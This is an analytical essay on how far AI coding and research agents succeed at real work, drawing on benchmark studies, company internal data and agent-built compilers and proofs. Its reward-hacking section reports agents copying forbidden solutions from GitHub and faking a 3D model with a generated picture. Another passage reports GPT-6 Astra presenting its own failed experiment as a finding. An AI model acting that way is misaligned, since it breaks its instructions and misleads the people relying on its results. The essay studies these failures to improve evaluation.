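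The comparison with people puts agents at a disadvantage, because they had one attempt and no feedback, while the merged human patches in METR's sample came out of the normal process of submitting a change, getting comments and revising it. METR says its results do not show a limit on what agents can do, and it expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems. But METR also made the review easier on agents by telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which had been a problem in all four passing submissions the year before.

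Small defects can be quick to fix, but the user first has to read the code and find them. A missing page of documentation, for example, takes minutes to write, and an agent can write it if asked. METR estimated in 2025 that repairing a submission that failed the tests takes 48 minutes and writing the code from scratch takes 78, so even a failed submission would save its user half an hour. But these estimates seem to leave out the time spent reading the code and finding the faults. In a trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced open-source developers, including some from these same two projects, worked more slowly when they could use AI. METR sees the unmergeable submissions as part of the explanation.

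So the reply refutes the claim that half of the agents' passing work is worthless. It is less reassuring for someone who wants to delegate a task and not think about it again, because someone still has to know about a defect to fix it, even if the fix takes only five minutes.

Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark that grades code by maintainers' standards. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects, spent over 40 hours on each and defined what would make a submission mergeable. Grading combines tests with a weighted list of criteria, and a submission that fails any criterion marked as a blocker scores zero. Cognition reports 81% fewer false passes than on SWE-bench Pro and found in June 2026 that even the most capable models struggled. Cognition isn't neutral, since it sells its own coding agent, Devin, but that gives it no obvious reason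 to make agents look bad.

### A merge is not proof either

Maintainers also miss problems in agents' code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines agents' attempts to make software faster, which anybody can check by timing the program. Of 30 such fixes that maintainers had merged, 18 delivered the improvement on the main workload, and nine produced no significant gain or made the program slower. Twenty-eight of the fixes came with tests, but in 17 cases those tests also passed on the old code, so they could not have shown an improvement. Nearly half of the fixes changed the program's behaviour on inputs that their tests didn't cover.

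Ordinary changes have a better record after merging. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed agents' merged submissions for 30 days and found that 4.5% needed a verified fix, 1.62 times the rate for human submissions.

That is a clear difference, but more than 95% of the merged submissions needed no such fix in the first month. Some problems would take longer to appear. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that submissions written with an agent's help are less likely than human ones to modify or delete existing tests. Tests that nobody updates gradually stop matching the program, so passing them becomes weaker evidence that the program works.

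### Grading whole deliverables

A patch to an existing project is a small part of what people pay developers for. Three recent tests cover larger pieces of work, and only one consists entirely of software tasks.

The Remote Labor Index contains 240 freelance projects that real clients commissioned. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the paid professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5%, or six projects, when the index came out. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%.

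Better models account for only part of the rise. The newer agents also had a stronger scaffold. A second agent criticised each deliverable as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revised it. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because it costs more to run.

Most of the index has little to do with programming. The Center lists 3D design, architecture, graphic design, video, audio, data analysis and web apps, and it gives no separate success rate for data analysis or web apps. Success on the index also doesn't fall as projects take people longer. The Center mentions coding as work that would take a person hours but takes current models minutes, so 15.8% is probably too low for software, though these results don't show by how much.

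The index is more useful here as evidence about automated grading. The Center built an AI judge that opened both deliverables and assessed whether a client would accept the agent's. The Center set the judge's threshold so that its acceptance rate for four earlier models matched the human graders' rate of about 3%. The judge accepted far too much of the newer models' work.

| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
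|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order. An automated grader calibrated on last year's agents may therefore be good enough for comparing agents but badly wrong about how often they succeed.

*LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 software tasks that would take an expert over 1,000 minutes (about 17 hours) on average. Some involve building a program from scratch, and others extending, repairing or restructuring an existing one. The automatic grading doesn't measure code quality, but it gives credit for each completed step, which shows how far an unsuccessful agent got.

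The best agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, completed 50.7% of the steps but only 16.7% of the tasks. It finished less than 30% of the required steps in 38% of its runs. In about a fifth of its runs, it also broke something that had worked before, even though over 99% of the checks on existing features still passed. One broken feature is enough to make a delivery unusable, but it barely changes an average over all the checks.

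These scores date from February 2026, and the tasks were chosen to be hard. Feng and colleagues started with 958 university assignments and 50 practical workflows, tested Codex on them and discarded the many it could already do. METR's curve for Opus 4.6 would predict success on roughly 45% of 17-hour tasks. Much of the difference between that prediction and these scores probably comes from how the tasks were selected.

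The agents also did far better with test results or human help. Opus 4.6 solved 25% of the tasks at least once in three independent attempts. When it could see the test results after each attempt and correct its work, it solved 55% by the third. Starting with a human plan raised the single-attempt rate to 58%, and adding occasional human guidance raised it to 62%. With only 20 tasks, the differences among 55%, 58% and 62% mean little, but all three are more than triple the unaided single-attempt rate.

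Epoch AI tested agents on its own employees' work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Only the data tools are clearly software, although other tasks involve some programming. Each of six models received a workspace, a Google account and about the same background information as a new employee, and had one attempt without human help.

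In October 2026 the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI applies to its staff. But Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that every task would have been sent back if an employee had submitted it. In one, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a major finding about the models. A reader who saw only the polished result could easily have believed it.

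Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the test in November with those two newer models and four others, and again none met the employee standard. The agents did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, so the overall result understates how well they do on software. Epoch AI had also removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If tasks are dropped once agents can do them, the test will keep showing that agents fail at the remaining ones.

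Results like these depend heavily on the grader's standard. Fortune (2026) reported on MIT research that scored AI output from 1 to 9 on work outside software. In late 2025, about 65% of the output reached a 7, meaning it was usable without edits. The chance of a 9, for superior work, never rose above 50%. A 7 is enough for many internal tools. The Remote Labor Index requires work as good as a professional's, so its figures and MIT's aren't interchangeable.

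### When agents get the score without doing the work

So far the agents have mostly tried to do the task and fallen short. Reward hacking is a separate problem, because a run that involves it counts as a success unless somebody notices.

In several runs of METR's 2025 study, the agent found the maintainers' finished solution on GitHub. The instructions forbade it to look at any later version of the code, but the projects are public and the agent had internet access. METR discovered these runs while reviewing the code by hand. It then checked every other run on the same tasks, found a few more cases and excluded all the affected runs.

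FrontierCode lets agents use the internet but, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, scores a run zero, rather than excluding it, if the agent consulted a source containing the solution. This choice affects the result. If an agent passes 40 of 100 runs but copied the answer in ten of those 40, its uncorrected success rate is 40%. Excluding the ten runs leaves 30 successes in 90, or 33%, while scoring them zero gives 30%.

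Neither correction is obviously right. Excluding the runs in which the agent copied a solution assumes it would otherwise have done as well on them as on the rest, which overstates its ability if it mostly copies when it is stuck. Scoring them zero could understate its ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks without copying. Zero is the more sensible choice for somebody deciding what to delegate, since new work won't have a finished solution online.

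Evaluators can also make cheating harder by hiding the tests, as METR did, so that the agent can't write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Hidden tests don't help when the agent can fake the product itself. For one project in the Remote Labor Index, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was a crude, untextured shape. The human evaluators could discover this by opening the 3D file, but the Center for AI Safety argues that an AI judge will miss such a fake if it can't operate the design software reliably.

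These corrections remove only the cheating that somebody finds, so a corrected success rate can still be too high. The risk is greatest when a program does all the grading and nobody reads the work.

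## How often do agents finish delegated work unaided inside AI companies?

AI companies' internal records are a better guide than benchmarks to how agents cope with ordinary work. Benchmarks include only tasks that their builders can describe completely and grade, but employees delegating their own work aren't limited to such tasks. OpenAI, which has published the most detailed figures, estimates that in October 2026 its agents finished, without anyone stepping in, 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

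### How OpenAI judges success

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) covers the use of coding agents in the company's research organisation, which includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects as well as scientists. OpenAI measured whether agents succeeded with an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that labels the records of other agents' work, and grouped the tasks by difficulty, based on an estimate of how long a person would take.

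OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcome it could determine. Suppose the classifier can determine the outcome of 60 out of every 100 tasks and labels 46% of those as successes. That makes about 28 successes, so the real success rate could be anywhere from 28% to 68%, depending on the other 40 tasks. Tasks with a clear outcome are probably easier for an agent, since the agent can often see the outcome too. If so, leaving out the rest makes agents look better than they are.

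Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. (The hours are human time. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, mistakenly gives them as the time the agents took.)

### Success by length and type of task

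OpenAI published a follow-up on 18 November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, with estimates of unassisted success, meaning that the agent finished the task without a person stepping in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these rates:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
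| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates differ even more by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users.

Some of that difference may arise because human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Someone who monitors a training run for three hours spends much of that time waiting, while someone who writes inference code for three hours has to think throughout. But other signs also suggest that agents are good at operational work. In September, OpenAI mentioned that attendance had fallen at the office hours where several teams helped researchers troubleshoot experiments, and that one team had stopped holding them.

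### What people choose to delegate

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, which could have raised or lowered the success rate. The rise since March therefore does not measure improvement in the agents alone.

Researchers may have learned which tasks agents are good at and delegated more of them. If half of the delegated tasks were monitoring and half were inference code, the rates above would give an average of 52%. If monitoring then grew to three quarters of the tasks, the average would rise to about 66% even if the agents had not improved.

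Researchers may also have started to delegate harder work as the agents improved. Suppose an agent's success rate doubles from 30% to 60% on routine tasks and triples from 10% to 30% on hard ones. If 90% of the work remains routine, the overall rate rises from 28% to 57%. If researchers respond by making half of their requests hard, it rises only to 45%, which understates how much the agent improved.

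People have become more ambitious in what they delegate. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the share of individual users of OpenAI's Codex who submitted at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours had risen nearly tenfold since the start of the year. OpenAI also reports that its researchers increasingly delegate longer and higher-level tasks. Grouping tasks by length removes part of this effect, but doesn't account for a shift towards harder tasks of the same length. It isn't clear whether this shift or researchers' better choice of tasks has affected the rates more.

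The 46% covers only tasks that researchers chose to delegate. They rarely hand over a task they expect to be hopeless, and high-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text that OpenAI's agents produce. An agent that had to take on every two-to-four-hour task in a researcher's job would almost certainly succeed less often.

### When a person steps in

If an agent's unassisted success rate is 25%, the other 75% of tasks include some that it completed with help. Udinmwen (2026), in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half…*, wrongly describes the remaining inference tasks as failures. OpenAI found that more than half of the successes on tasks of four to eight hours involved an intervention, so the overall success rate for those tasks was more than twice the unassisted rate. If the unassisted rate were 20%, for example, the overall rate would be over 40%.

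Some interventions rescue a run that would have failed, while others supply a password or a preference that the user forgot to mention. An agent may also be right to stop and ask. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes an Anthropic example in which Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. Most companies would want an agent to ask, but a strict count of unassisted successes would exclude this run.

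This helps to explain how OpenAI could announce in September that it had an "automated research intern" when its agents still needed help with most of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed. OpenAI says the intern can carry out some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but defines it as working under human direction. OpenAI's researchers evidently value such help. The median respondent in a survey of 101 of the company's people said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount in return for three months of access to frontier agents, though the question was hypothetical.

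The number of interventions also depends on how closely people watch. In October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once, and agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. Nobody can follow that much work step by step, so a researcher who used to correct an agent halfway through may now let it finish and then send a new request. If the classifier treats that request as a separate task, the number of interventions falls even though the agent needs as much correction as before.

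Spending on agents has grown much faster than their success rates. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, measures usage at the prices OpenAI charges its customers. The median researcher's use rose from just over $600 a day in mid-August to $2,400 in October. OpenAI attributes the rise partly to more expensive models and changes in the models' behaviour and scaffolds, so researchers didn't necessarily delegate four times as much work. Grendel1209 (2026), in the LessWrong thread *Grendel1209's Shortform*, notes that the number of experiments per researcher has meanwhile almost levelled off.

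### Figures from Google and Anthropic

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated the company's AI research and development from end to end, though agents are automating some components of the work while people remain involved. The ratios Naam calculated from Google's data on its employees' use of agents imply a horizon of about nine minutes at 80% success. His ratios for OpenAI imply about 12 minutes.

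Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index in September of how much of the company's work AI does, not how often AI succeeds. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, chat messages and other documents of July 2026 and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI carry out each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator rated it on Epoch AI's automation scale, which runs from no AI involvement to fully autonomous operation.

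In August, Claude "led" about 26% of the work, meaning it did most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. That was up from less than 1% in February. Claude at least collaborated on over 90% of the work, but none of it was fully autonomous. So much work was just below the threshold for leading that a modest improvement could move a large part of it above the threshold, so the increase may overstate how much Claude's abilities improved. Claude also took part in the ratings, which is another reason for caution. And because a person supervises the work Claude leads, a task can count towards the 26% even if Claude needed several corrections.

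Anthropic also reports that in August its monitoring system checked more than a billion agent decisions before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. These automated checks look for dangerous actions, and an agent can get a task completely wrong without being blocked. The low block rate therefore doesn't indicate how often agents finish tasks unaided.

### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

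METR's chart put the best agents' 50% horizon at about a working week by November 2026, while OpenAI's agents finished fewer than half of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided. Naam, writing three days after OpenAI's second report, argues from this mismatch that the best-known charts of AI progress are wrong. His argument has five premises:

1. METR's chart and forecasts such as AI 2027, a scenario of rapid progress towards superintelligence, lead people to expect agents that can soon do very long tasks in real jobs.
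2. Where a model has no published METR horizon, its score on a general capability index gives a reasonable estimate of one.
3. Data from OpenAI and Google show how long a task their agents can complete in real work.
4. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates for the same models are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's.
5. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend or AI 2027 would predict.

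Naam concludes that the charts mislead people about what agents can do now and how fast they are improving. He attributes the error to benchmarks' need for tidy tasks that a program can score, and does not accuse anyone of bad faith.

The benchmark side of the comparison uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A newer model's METR horizon is estimated from its index score, based on how the two are related in models that have both. Horizons have grown exponentially while index scores have risen roughly in a straight line, so each additional point multiplies the horizon. If five points correspond to one doubling, a score ten points too high makes the estimated horizon four times too long.

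Naam makes the conversion in two ways. The first compares each company's internal data with the index scores of its own models, which gives the ratios of 33 and 41. The second uses the best model available anywhere on 1 September, which gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies the internal horizons given above, 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. If the ratio of 33 uses the same 12 minutes, the matched benchmark estimate for OpenAI is about 6.6 hours.

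OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check of Naam's 12-minute figure. If typical tasks in the two groups take 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes, fitting METR's logistic curve to October's rates of 46% and 35% gives a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. So Naam's figure is plausible, and it seems to describe unassisted success. But the 80% horizon is much less certain than the 50% horizon, because it is far shorter than the tasks in the data, which take two hours or more.

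### Is the index to blame?

One objection Naam lists is that the index may be a poor basis for estimating horizons. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in ability as going from 85 to 100. The size of each step depends on the statistical model behind the index. The post adds that the index and METR's horizons may share measurement faults, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

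The objection makes little difference for OpenAI's models. The 50% horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra implies an 80% horizon of four to eight hours, and Naam's figure of 6.6 hours is well within that range.

The 26.7-hour figure is harder to defend. Given METR's usual five- to tenfold gap between the two horizons, it implies a 50% horizon of three to seven working weeks, at a time when the best measured models were at about one week. Naam's ratios of 133 and 177 are therefore probably several times too high, and the matched ratios are the better guide.

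### Is Anthropic ahead?

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies in Naam's comparison. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives this objection some support. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. But METR did not run a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

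Others doubt that coding agents caused this acceleration. A recent comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running LessWrong thread, points out that progress in OpenAI's models sped up similarly in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to have caused it. The usual explanation is large-scale training in reasoning, which may have sped up Anthropic's progress a year later. Grendel1209 argues that OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so if agents had nearly doubled Anthropic's pace, OpenAI should have seen large gains too.

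A lead for Anthropic would not change Naam's ratio of 33, because that ratio compares OpenAI's agents at work with OpenAI's models on benchmarks. The objection would work only if Anthropic's agents lost less of their benchmark performance on real work than OpenAI's do. Anthropic's automation index doesn't show whether they do, because it gives no success rates by length of task. Naam criticizes Anthropic, with some justification, for not publishing data as detailed as OpenAI's.

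### Impossible tasks

Employees sometimes ask for things that no agent or person could deliver, perhaps because the data no longer exist or the idea behind the request is wrong. METR tries to remove faulty tasks from its suite, but nobody filters a company's real requests in this way. Impossible requests are the third objection on Naam's list, and they have a surprisingly large effect at 80% success.

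Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of ten hours on tasks that are possible, and its success falls with length along METR's curve with a β of 0.86. Mixing in impossible tasks of every length has the following effect:

| Share of impossible tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 h | 2 h |
| 10% | 7.7 h | 53 min |
| 15% | 6.6 h | 24 min |
| 20% | 5.5 h | none |

If 15% of tasks are impossible, the agent must complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and it is that reliable only on very short tasks. If 20% are impossible, it can't reach 80% at any task length. An 80% horizon of 12 minutes may therefore partly reflect impossible tasks. OpenAI excludes uncertain outcomes, which probably removes some of these tasks, but one that clearly couldn't be done would still count as a failure.

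The 50% horizon is much less sensitive to impossible tasks, so we can use it to test the objection. METR puts GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon at 40 hours, about 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes implied by OpenAI's October rates. Impossible tasks could explain why the gap grows to 33-fold at 80%, but they can't plausibly explain the 18-fold gap at 50%.

### Help, familiarity and the classifier

A larger part of the gap may come from counting every assisted task as a failure. METR's tasks are self-contained, so the agent rarely needs to ask questions, whereas a researcher's request often leaves something out. Suppose half of OpenAI's successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October involved an intervention, slightly less than the share it reported in September. Its agents would then have completed 70% of those tasks, with or without help. A curve with a β of 0.86 through that point has an 80% horizon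 of about three hours, so METR's estimate would be only about twice as long.

That is the most generous way to count, because some of the interventions must have saved runs that would otherwise have failed. OpenAI also changed its method between the two reports, so the September share may not apply to October. The calculation still shows that the ratio of 33 depends heavily on what counts as success. Naam's count is right for a user who wants to hand over a task and leave, but less suitable for judging whether METR overestimated what agents can do with complete instructions.

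The human times may not be comparable either. METR's horizons are closer to the times of outsiders, who took five to 18 times as long as maintainers in its small test. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long a researcher who already knows the code would take, this difference alone could reduce the ratio from 33 to between two and seven. If it estimates a skilled outsider's time, familiarity with the code doesn't explain any of the ratio. Multiplying the corrections for familiarity and interventions would exaggerate their effect, because interventions often give an agent the same background information that a newcomer needs.

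The classifier's mistakes could also distort the horizon estimates. If it mislabelled one success in ten as a failure and one failure in ten as a success, an agent would need a true success rate of 87.5% to score 80%. With a β of 0.86, the measured 80% horizon would be about half the true one, and the 50% horizon would be unchanged. But AI graders tend to count too many failures as successes, as the AI judge for the Remote Labor Index did with newer models. If OpenAI's classifier is similarly lenient, OpenAI's agents succeed less often than the company reports, and the gap with METR's horizons is wider than Naam estimates.

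### Is the gap growing?

If the gap is growing, as Naam claims, that matters more than its current size. If agents did 33 times worse on real work than benchmarks suggest but improved just as fast, their performance on real work would trail the benchmarks by about a year and a half, assuming a doubling time of 3.6 months. If their performance on real work improved much more slowly, the delay would keep growing.

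OpenAI's rates for March and October provide a partial test, though over a longer period than Naam uses. The result depends on whether the two months have separate slopes (β) or share one. The table uses the same typical task lengths as before and a shared β of 0.83, halfway between the two separate values.

| | 50% horizon, March | 50% horizon, October | 80% horizon, March | 80% horizon, October |
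|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate slopes | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 13 min | 16 min |
| Shared slope | 37 min | 2 h 30 min | 7 min | 28 min |

With separate slopes, the 80% horizon barely changed in seven months, which fits Naam's claim, but the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months. With a shared slope, both horizons grew fourfold, doubling about every three and a half months, as fast as in METR's chart.

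The stagnation at 80% therefore comes from the slope, which here depends on only two success rates per month. METR also had difficulty estimating slopes, even with far more data, and a shared slope predicted its held-out results best. So these rates are not enough to conclude that progress is slower in real work than on benchmarks. They also don't show that it is equally fast, because part of the rise could come from a change in what researchers delegate. OpenAI could separate model improvement from changes in delegation by giving each new model the same sample of its researchers' past requests.

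## What have agents achieved on projects of weeks or months?

In 2026, OpenAI's agents finished fewer than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks unaided, but other agents completed projects that would probably take people months or years. Three of the largest are a C compiler and computer-checked proofs of two famous theorems. The figures below come from the companies that ran these projects. The November row covers a second run at the first theorem, in which the agents had more help at the start.

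| Project | Agents | Agent running time | Output tokens | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler (February) | 16 | two weeks | 140 million | 100,000 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem (August) | dozens | 11 days | 6 billion | 13 million |
| Fermat's Last Theorem again (November) | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | about 2 billion | about 2 million |
| Finite simple groups (October) | dozens | 24 days | – | 43.1 million |

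### A C compiler

A compiler turns the code that people write into instructions that a processor can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler from scratch, with no internet access. He ran them in a simple loop. An agent claimed a piece of work by saving a small file in a shared folder, changed the code, merged its changes with everyone else's and stopped. The loop then started a new session with an empty context, so the agent had to learn the state of the project from notes left in earlier sessions.

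The two-week project was split into nearly 2,000 sessions, and no agent worked on it for the full two weeks. Even if all 16 agents ran around the clock, the sessions averaged less than three hours each. They cost about $10 each, or just under $20,000 in total.

Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests and feedback the agents received. He watched for mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. Near the end, the agents often broke an old feature when they added a new one, so he set up automatic checks to block such changes.

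Carlini also had to rescue the project when the agents got stuck on its main goal, compiling the core of the Linux operating system. Until then, each agent had worked on a different failing test. Linux was a single task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini used GCC, an established C compiler, as a reference. A new test program compiled most of the Linux files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the result failed to run, the fault had to be in the files compiled by the agents' compiler, and further rounds could narrow it down. This let each agent work on a different bug again.

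The finished compiler can build a working Linux for three families of processors, as well as large programs such as the database PostgreSQL, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites. But it can't yet replace GCC. On ordinary PC processors, it relies on GCC to compile the code for one stage of starting Linux, because its own version is over 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. Two companion tools that turn its output into a finished program were still buggy, so Carlini used GCC's in his demonstration. The programs it produces are less efficient than those GCC produces with all optimizations turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults but only partly succeeded. He concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of the model, so a third week would probably not have helped much.

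Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler toolkit LLVM, reviewed the code. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that Lattner was generally impressed, but argued that design and stewardship matter more as AI automates the writing of code.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is a whole number above 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. The agents had to formalize it, which means writing it out in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. They followed a published exposition of Wiles's argument and adapted 106 files from two earlier projects.

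The agents shared their work through a platform called Prove2Me. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University laboratory that developed it, describes it as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. An agent could prove a statement, split it into smaller ones, or look up which statements were ready to work on. Anthropic reports that the only mathematical input from people was occasional instructions from Tianyi Peng, who designed the platform, such as to finish a particular theorem soon. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no Lean except the one line that states the goal.

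Lean rejects faulty proofs but doesn't check whether a plan is any good. An agent could waste its work by proving a large theorem from a smaller statement that later turns out to be false, so the agents reviewed one another's statements before anyone tried to prove them. Single reviews were not reliable. On the last day, one agent approved a false statement after only reasoning about a case, and another agent calculated that case and found a counterexample. Less than two hours before the end, an agent discovered after a colleague's objection that it had approved another false statement. These errors wasted time but could not make the final theorem wrong, since every statement in the tree eventually needed a proof that Lean accepted.

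The platform checked each proof separately, so Anthropic recompiled all 29,511 theorems as one project. That build fails if the proof has a gap or assumes anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. One outside tool confirmed that the agents had proved the right statement, and a second, independently written checker accepted the whole proof. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from Xena, a blog on mathematics in Lean, explains that Lean code from an AI needs tests like these before readers can rely on it, and that in many cases, including the 722 papers OpenAI released in October, nobody has yet run them systematically.

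The proof is correct and complete, but it is not mergeable into Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. Claude listed the reasons in an assessment that Anthropic published:

- About two in five of the theorem statements inside the proof files repeat, word for word, a statement in another file. One basic lemma appears in over 300 files.
- The big intermediate theorems cover only the special cases that this proof needs, so other mathematicians can't cite them as the general results.
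- The published files have no comments, and over 900 exceed Mathlib's limit on length.
- After an update to Lean and Mathlib, 19% of the proof files needed individual repairs.

Nobody knows how long people would take to do the same work. The agents' 11 days are usually compared with the five-year grant that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London holds to formalize the theorem (reported in The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*), but the two projects make different products. Buzzard's is building general, readable mathematics that others can reuse, with a person reviewing every change, and in its current phase it assumes some deep results from before the 1990s. People would very likely need years to produce the agents' version, though that is a guess.

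The cost is also uncertain. Six billion output tokens would cost $240,000 at the $40 per million listed in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The text the agents read would cost extra, and in the compiler project they read 14 times as much as they wrote.

In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) described a repeat with 1,000 agents and an early version of that model. This time the agents had only general tools, such as a shared database, and no researcher steered them. They finished in just over a day, and their proof was a seventh as long as the first, so much of the August proof's length was unnecessary. But Anthropic gave them 60 statements to prove (59 milestones and the theorem itself), the definitions these used, and 47 lemmas from the August proof. Much of the planning was therefore done before they started,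 so the result is not a second success at the original task.

### The classification of finite simple groups

In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), Axiom announced a complete Lean version of the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which its engineers and mathematicians produced by directing dozens of agents. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same. The classification is a complete list of the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

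People did more in this project than in the Fermat project. The project's website, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues), lists 31 contributors and shows the blueprint that the agents received at the start, with 108 milestones drawn from 139 papers and books. If all 31 people had worked full time for the 24 days, they would have worked about 26 months in total. The true figure is surely much lower, but this was still a large team using agents rather than agents working alone.

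Besides many small slips in the published proof, Axiom found 34 noteworthy places where the team had to depart from the published record. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) reports that the theorem is true but its proof was wrong. The project therefore had to prove it another way, which went beyond translating the published proof. People had relied on that proof for decades, and its mistakes came to light because the project used Lean.

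Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* (2026) came out a week later. It is a version of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry, and Axiom presents its 16 million lines as a single library that other proofs can import. If mathematicians build on it, the duplication in the first Fermat proof will look more like a result of how Anthropic organized the work than of a limit on what AI can write.

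### The attempts that failed

Each of these projects shows that agents can do work of this kind at least once. They can't be used to estimate a success rate, because the builders chose what to attempt and what to announce, though their accounts mention some failures.

Carlini had set the same compiler project for every model in the Claude 4 series. The earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program. The success in February came after several failures, but those were by weaker models, so we can't infer from them how often Opus 4.6 would succeed if Carlini restarted the project from scratch.

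"A number of" Claude's first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed before the move to Prove2Me. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic does not say how many attempts there were or what they cost, and the 11-day figure excludes them. About 7% of the final proof, not counting generated boilerplate, came from these attempts.

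Equipment failures can also interrupt agents' work. While preparing the November repeat, Anthropic had to stop or restart more than half of its runs with 100 agents because the machine they shared ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Giving each agent its own small virtual machine solved this. These failures were unrelated to the mathematics, and a company that wants a month of work from agents will run into similar problems.

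### Rebuilding whole programs, repeatedly

Companies often need similar work on ordinary software, such as rewriting an old program in a new language or moving it to a new system. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 helped its engineers complete "otherwise-infeasible software migrations", but that statement doesn't specify how much of the work the engineers did. Lattner expects rewrites and translations to become natural work for AI. This is plausible because the old program defines exactly what the new one should do.

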